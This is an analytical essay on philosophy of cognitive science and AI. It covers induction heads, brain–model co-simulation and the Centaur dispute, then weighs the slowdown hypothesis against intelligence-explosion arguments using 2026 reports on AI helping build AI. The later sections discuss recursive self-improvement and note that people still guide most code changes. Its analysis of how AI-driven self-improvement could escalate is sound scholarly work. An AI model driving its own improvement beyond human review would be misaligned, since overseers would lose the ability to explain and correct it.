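A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system and shows how their interactions produce the phenomenon. The best example in Angius and colleagues' article is the induction head, which Nelson Elhage and others described in 2021 in a small transformer with two attention layers. An attention head is one of several copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel within a layer. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes the model predict "B".

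Suppose a story introduces a character named "Mara Quill" and later mentions "Mara" again. The mechanism works in three steps:

1. A head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. The vector for "Quill" now records that "Mara" came before it.
2. When the model reaches the second "Mara", a head in the second layer looks for earlier tokens that followed "Mara". "Quill" gets a high score.
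3. The same head copies "Quill" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The attention mechanism turns scores into shares by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If "Quill" scores 5 and four other tokens each score 0, "Quill" receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) = 148.4 / 152.4, or about 97% of the attention. The model needs no prior knowledge of the name because the mechanism depends on the pattern rather than the particular words.

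Catherine Olsson and others linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Both appear suddenly, at the same visible point in training. To test whether one causes the other, Olsson's group altered the model's design to blend information about neighbouring tokens, which made it easier for induction heads to form. In-context learning changed at the point where they expected the heads to appear.

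This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the detailed account comes from very small models. Angius and colleagues call the overall picture of such mechanisms "scattered and modest". Researchers do not yet know many of the steps between an induction head and a sensible conversation.

The discovery also bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection about structured thought. A symbolic system can treat John as either the lover or the beloved because it separates each role from whatever fills it. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* treats induction heads as a "fuzzy" version of this ability, in which role and filler are only partly independent. If that is right, a network can process structure without merely copying a symbolic computer. It remains open whether people process structure the same way.

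### Using the model and the brain to explain each other

The third kind of explanation compares a language model with a brain doing the same task. In *Co-Simulations of Brain Language Processing using Neural Language Models*, Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2024) contrast it with the usual simulation method in cognitive science, in which researchers build a hypothesis into a machine and see whether the machine behaves like the animal.

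One of Perconti and Plebe's examples is RoboLobster, a robot built to test whether lobsters find food by steering according to the strength of the chemical signal at each antenna. The robot found the source from 60 centimetres away but not from 100, so its builders rejected the hypothesis. They could draw this conclusion because they knew which mechanism they had put into the robot. Language models differ because they were not built around a theory of the brain, and nobody fully understands the mechanisms they acquire in training.

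Angius and colleagues argue that researchers respond by using each opaque system to investigate the other, which they call co-simulation. Their main case is a 2023 study by Charlotte Caucheteux and others, who compared the language model GPT-2 with fMRI recordings from 304 people listening to short stories. The model's activity predicted activity in several language areas of the brain. Predictions improved by an average of 23% when the researchers added information about words still to come, and the best results came from looking about eight words ahead. Frontal areas matched longer forecasts than temporal areas did. Angius and colleagues interpret the study as first using the model to simulate the brain, and finally using the layered organisation of the cortex as a model of the transformer's layers.

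The first half of this description is convincing, but the second is less so. The finding about longer forecasts concerns the cortex, and the fitted formulas predict the brain's activity from the model's. A full co-simulation would also predict the model's activity from brain recordings and test the result by changing the model. Angius and colleagues knew of no study comparing transformers with brains that had intervened on the model in this way. The correlations are also open to Bowers and colleagues' objection that two systems can track the same features by different means.

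Co-simulation also fits poorly with strict incommensurability, because it relies on a common score for brain and model. The two positions are compatible only if incommensurability means that the systems work differently but can still be compared.

### The Centaur dispute

Researchers can conclude too much when a network behaves like a person. Acciai, Perconti and Plebe (2025), in *Social sentience in neural language models*, had OpenAI's models write autobiographical stories for characters of different ages, moods and genders. The models adjusted the coherence of the stories to suit the character. The researchers take this to suggest that transformers may be capable of a kind of narrative awareness, akin to a prelude to consciousness. But a model trained on many life stories could write coherent ones without any such awareness.

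The same problem is central to a dispute about Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), a critical comment, Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues also report that the extra training brought the model's internal activity closer to human brain activity.

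Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, considers Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accuse its makers of an "ascription fallacy", inferring human-like processing from human-like output. Centaur learned to reproduce human choices, so its success is weak evidence about how it produces them.

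They support this with a game in which players choose between two rockets. Each rocket goes to one planet 70% of the time and otherwise to another. The player then chooses between two aliens, whose chances of providing treasure change slowly. A model's score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each choice the player made. Lower scores are better, and random guessing scores −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Da Pelo and colleagues tested five general language models that had no special training on human choices but could look up information about the game's rewards.

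| Predictor | Average score | Equivalent probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Best general model, with reward information | 0.54 | 58% |
| Cognitive model designed for the game | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Best general model, current reward information withheld | 0.669 | 51% |

The near match in the first two rows is weak evidence that special training on human data adds little, because the last row shows that the general model fell almost to chance once it lost reward information about the current trial. Human players have to learn about the rewards by trial and error. Da Pelo and colleagues also advise caution in comparing the scores, because they estimated probabilities from repeated answers, while Centaur's came directly from the model.

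They also rate Centaur's plausibility as a model of the mind on a scale from 0 to 1, giving it 0.17 for human-like structure, 0.37 for breadth and 0.96 for its match with human behaviour. Structure counts for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each, which gives about 0.42. The low score for structure depends on debatable choices. For example, Centaur gets no credit for learning from feedback because its weights stay fixed during the game, even though in-context learning lets a transformer respond to recent events without changing its weights.

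The logical point still holds despite these weaknesses. Showing that the model and people process information in the same way would require evidence from inside the model, obtained through interventions like those on induction heads, and comparable evidence about people.

The best reply to the critics is that a model can advance cognitive science without working as the mind does. Binz and colleagues give an example in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of varying reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had produced the theory that people switch between two simple rules, counting the positive ratings or following the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that their model Centaur predicted correctly and this theory did not. In several, people had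 picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. They therefore replaced the switch with a weighted average of the two rules. The new theory predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and a person can read it, test it and find where it fails.

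## How the paper fits the authors' doubts about an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and later writers often call it the singularity. Plebe and Perconti argued against it in "The Slowdown Hypothesis", a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of essays for and against the idea edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues.

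Perconti and Plebe were sceptical about how quickly machine intelligence would advance, but they did not doubt that intelligent machines are possible. They found none of the philosophical objections to strong AI compelling, and thought that progress in neuroscience left the possibility open. In the recent history of AI and neuroscience, they saw that success at simulating one ability repeatedly revealed how many others it depended on. They offered this as an empirical trend and said they had no conclusive argument that it must continue.

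### A growing list of abilities

Plebe and Perconti turn the pattern into a simple model. They measure AI's distance from its goal by adding up the shortfall in each ability that researchers are trying to reproduce:

distance = sum of (1 − performance) over all abilities under study

Performance is 0 for a hopeless system and 1 for a fully intelligent one. Research steadily moves performance on every ability towards 1. But after some years, some abilities give rise to new ones, because what seemed to be one process turns out to be two, or because researchers find an unknown process while looking for a known one.

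Suppose researchers halve every shortfall each decade, and each ability reveals one new ability in the same time. They start with one ability and a distance of 1. After ten years, the first ability's shortfall is 0.5, but the new ability adds 1, so the distance is 1.5. It grows to 2.75 after twenty years and about 5.4 after thirty, although no ability has got worse. Plebe and Perconti also try gentler assumptions, in which later discoveries matter less and become rarer. The distance then stays around 1 for a century.

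Perconti and Plebe acknowledge that this distance is not an absolute measure of progress, because it covers only the abilities already under study. This limitation matters more than they allow. Suppose there are eight abilities in all, and each one that nobody has studied yet counts as 1. The full distance then falls from 8 to 7.5, then to 6.75, then to about 5.4. Machines improve faster each decade because more abilities are improving at once. The model explains why researchers might keep finding more work than they expected, but that is different from a slowdown in machines' progress.

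Plebe and Perconti make a better argument from a factor they leave out of the equations. Abilities have to work together, and understanding how they interact is often harder than simulating the abilities themselves. They also mention that one new approach can help many lines of research at once, which works in the opposite direction. Their main example is connectionism.

### The record up to 2012

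Vision is their most detailed case. Hubel and Wiesel's work on V1 in 1959 encouraged the belief that artificial vision comparable to human vision would follow, but V1 turned out to do only a small and relatively simple part of vision. Plebe and Perconti list 13 computer models from 1973 to 2007, each covering a separate part, such as the orientation of edges, constant colour under changing light, or faces. They admit that their selection is largely subjective.

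Plebe and Perconti's example from language is a recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman built in 1990. It learned some grammar and meaning from a vocabulary of a few words, and fast progress seemed likely to follow. They found no comparable result in the next twenty years.

They also argue that the goal had widened. Galileo ignored friction so that he could calculate how bodies fall, and early AI researchers similarly treated intelligence as computation in a mind without a body. Results accumulated quickly while the goal was something like arithmetic. Once researchers added emotion, metaphor, moral judgement and social understanding, knowledge spread across more topics instead of accumulating.

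Plebe and Perconti discount two of IBM's successes, the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-show winner Watson. They describe Deep Blue as a system for searching some 700,000 grandmaster games, although it mainly calculated ahead through possible moves. Either way, it could only play chess. They add that neither machine used anything known about the brain, so advances in neuroscience could not improve them. They had more hope for IBM's chips that imitate neurons, but expected slow progress because nobody knew what the circuits should compute.

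An intelligence explosion depends on machines that can design machines. Perconti and Plebe knew of no artificial system that could design a new algorithm, and the ability had not appeared even in an early form.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eden and colleagues published a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the idea of an intelligence explosion. He reads the slowdown hypothesis as a claim of diminishing returns, in which each gain in intelligence takes more effort than the last, and objects that gains came faster as evolution went on. More than 500 million years separate the first brains from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, but only about 4 million separate *Australopithecus* from modern people. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in the history of technology, where output has grown with roughly constant effort, though not always exponentially.

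Feedback would then add to this, because when AI systems design AI systems, each system's intelligence helps produce the next. Natural selection and human programmers do not grow with the intelligence they produce. Yudkowsky compares this feedback to a nuclear pile in which each neutron produces 1.0006 new ones on average. The number of neutrons less than doubles after 1,000 rounds but grows about 400-fold after 10,000.

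Yudkowsky complains that models without an intelligence explosion either leave out the feedback from machines that speed up research or ignore the record of evolution and technology. He puts Plebe and Perconti's model in the second group, but the first complaint also applies. Their equations have no term for this feedback, and they address it separately by saying that no machine could yet speed up research.

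The evolutionary evidence is suggestive, but people owe much of their success to knowledge passed down over generations, so it is hard to say how much of it is due to larger brains alone. The nuclear comparison assumes the point in dispute, that gains in intelligence would keep producing further gains. If each neutron led to an average of 0.9994 new neutrons instead of 1.0006, the reaction would die away.

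### What diminishing returns would do

A simple growth rule helps to separate the claims. It is only an illustration, and neither side proposed it:

rate of growth = I to the power a

Here *I* is the intelligence of AI systems, in arbitrary units starting at 1, and *a* is how strongly the current level contributes to further improvement.

| a | I at time 0.9 | I at time 0.99 | Course of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
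| −1 | 1.67 | 1.73 | Slows down |
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 2.24 | Speeds up, but by a falling percentage |
| 1 | 2.46 | 2.69 | Exponential |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | Becomes infinite at time 1 |

Growth slows in absolute terms only if a is negative. When a is 0.5, returns diminish, since doubling I raises the rate of growth by only 41%, but I still grows faster all the time. The word "slowdown" suggests a negative value, which Yudkowsky's examples make hard to believe. But Plebe and Perconti only need a to be no greater than 1 to deny a runaway explosion, and his examples do not rule that out. The value of a also depends on how intelligence is measured, and there is no agreed scale.

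### Whether the 2012 and 2020 positions agree

The 2020 paper's thesis is compatible with doubting an intelligence explosion, because a network can help explain human vision without being able to design a better network. Plebe and Perconti have also been consistently open to machine intelligence, and by 2025 they and their colleagues were asking how machines think rather than whether they can.

The two positions are less consistent about how progress happens. In their 2012 chapter, Plebe and Perconti expected progress to depend on neuroscience. Krizhevsky's network, which appeared the same year, learned all its stages of processing together from labelled photographs, without a separate model for each part of the visual system. Deep learning then advanced without detailed models of the brain, and by 2021 Plebe and Perconti were reviewing evidence that models that copy the brain more closely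 do not perform better.

Language is an even clearer counterexample. Elman's network learned by predicting the next word, and much larger networks trained on nearly the same task now converse and write. Plebe and Perconti had mentioned this kind of shared advance when discussing connectionism, but they had expected the interactions between lines of research to worsen the slowdown overall.

In 2012, Perconti and Plebe had also cited theories of embodied and social cognition as reasons why the list of necessary abilities was growing. In 2020, they were asking why networks without bodies, actions or context most closely resembled the visual cortex. Some items on the 2012 list may matter for understanding people without being necessary for a capable machine.

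Any forecast that ties the pace of AI to the pace of brain science is therefore much weaker than it was in 2012, and doubts about an intelligence explosion need another basis.

### A sceptical case that does not depend on the brain

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he questions whether growth would then stay fast for long enough to take them several orders of magnitude further. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and asks for correspondingly strong evidence.

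Fast growth in the past is not enough to conclude that growth will continue, because it often levels off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and others published a model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The actual population is a little over 8 billion.

One reason to expect levelling off is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

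Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be shortened, the program can never become more than ten times faster, however much the rest improves. Hardware also has physical and financial limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

Thorstad cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and others found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became that much more intelligent.

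This case is stronger than the one from 2012, but parts of it are less decisive than they look. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving at the usual pace because companies put in far more labour and money. AI systems could add research labour much faster than universities can train people. An intelligence explosion would depend on whether that labour grows faster than the problems get harder, which we can't determine from falling productivity alone.

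The chess result depends on the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's arguments are most convincing against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, and give much less reason to doubt a large acceleration that lasts a few years.

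### Evidence from 2026

Plebe and Perconti's statement that no machine can design an algorithm is out of date. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, for example, found new algorithms for multiplying matrices in 2022. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems now help the laboratory's researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. It is still unclear how much this speeds up the whole process.

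In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components were becoming automated with humans still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

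This happened while AI was writing most of the code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Thorstad's bottleneck argument explains how both can be true. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model and AI makes it ten times faster, the total time falls only from 100 to 73, a speed-up of 1.37 times. If writing code took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only 1.43 times.

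In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But Faisal points out that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

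His remarks are some evidence, since he knows how the models were built and the later ones came out after the October report. But they are a general judgement, while the report directly addressed end-to-end acceleration. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

AI could also speed up research in ways other than faster coding. If computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, an AI system that chose experiments twice as efficiently as people do would have much the same effect as doubling the number of computers. Someone would still have to decide which problems are worth the effort. The evidence so far shows that the feedback Yudkowsky described has begun, but not that it is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

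### Intelligence without accountability

Plebe and Perconti returned to the slowdown hypothesis in 2020, this time taking deep learning into account. They now thought that intelligence might spread through smart devices and the internet until nobody could be said to own or use it, and considered this more likely than a single superintelligence. In their 2022 book, they forecast a near future in which intelligence is everywhere but its bearer is hard to identify. They warn that this intelligence could be "without accountability".

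This forecast concerns where intelligence will be found and who will be responsible for it, so it is compatible with either slow or explosive growth. It has also held up better than the idea that progress would depend on advances in neuroscience. At Google DeepMind, AI already writes most of the production code, and it is becoming harder to say who wrote a particular piece of code.

However, accountability does not have to disappear along with authorship. A company can be answerable for its product whether a person or a machine wrote the code, just as a carmaker can be liable for a fault that no single employee caused. And because people guide most code changes, someone can still explain them. Explaining them will become harder if people stop reviewing the work, even if machines never improve fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion.
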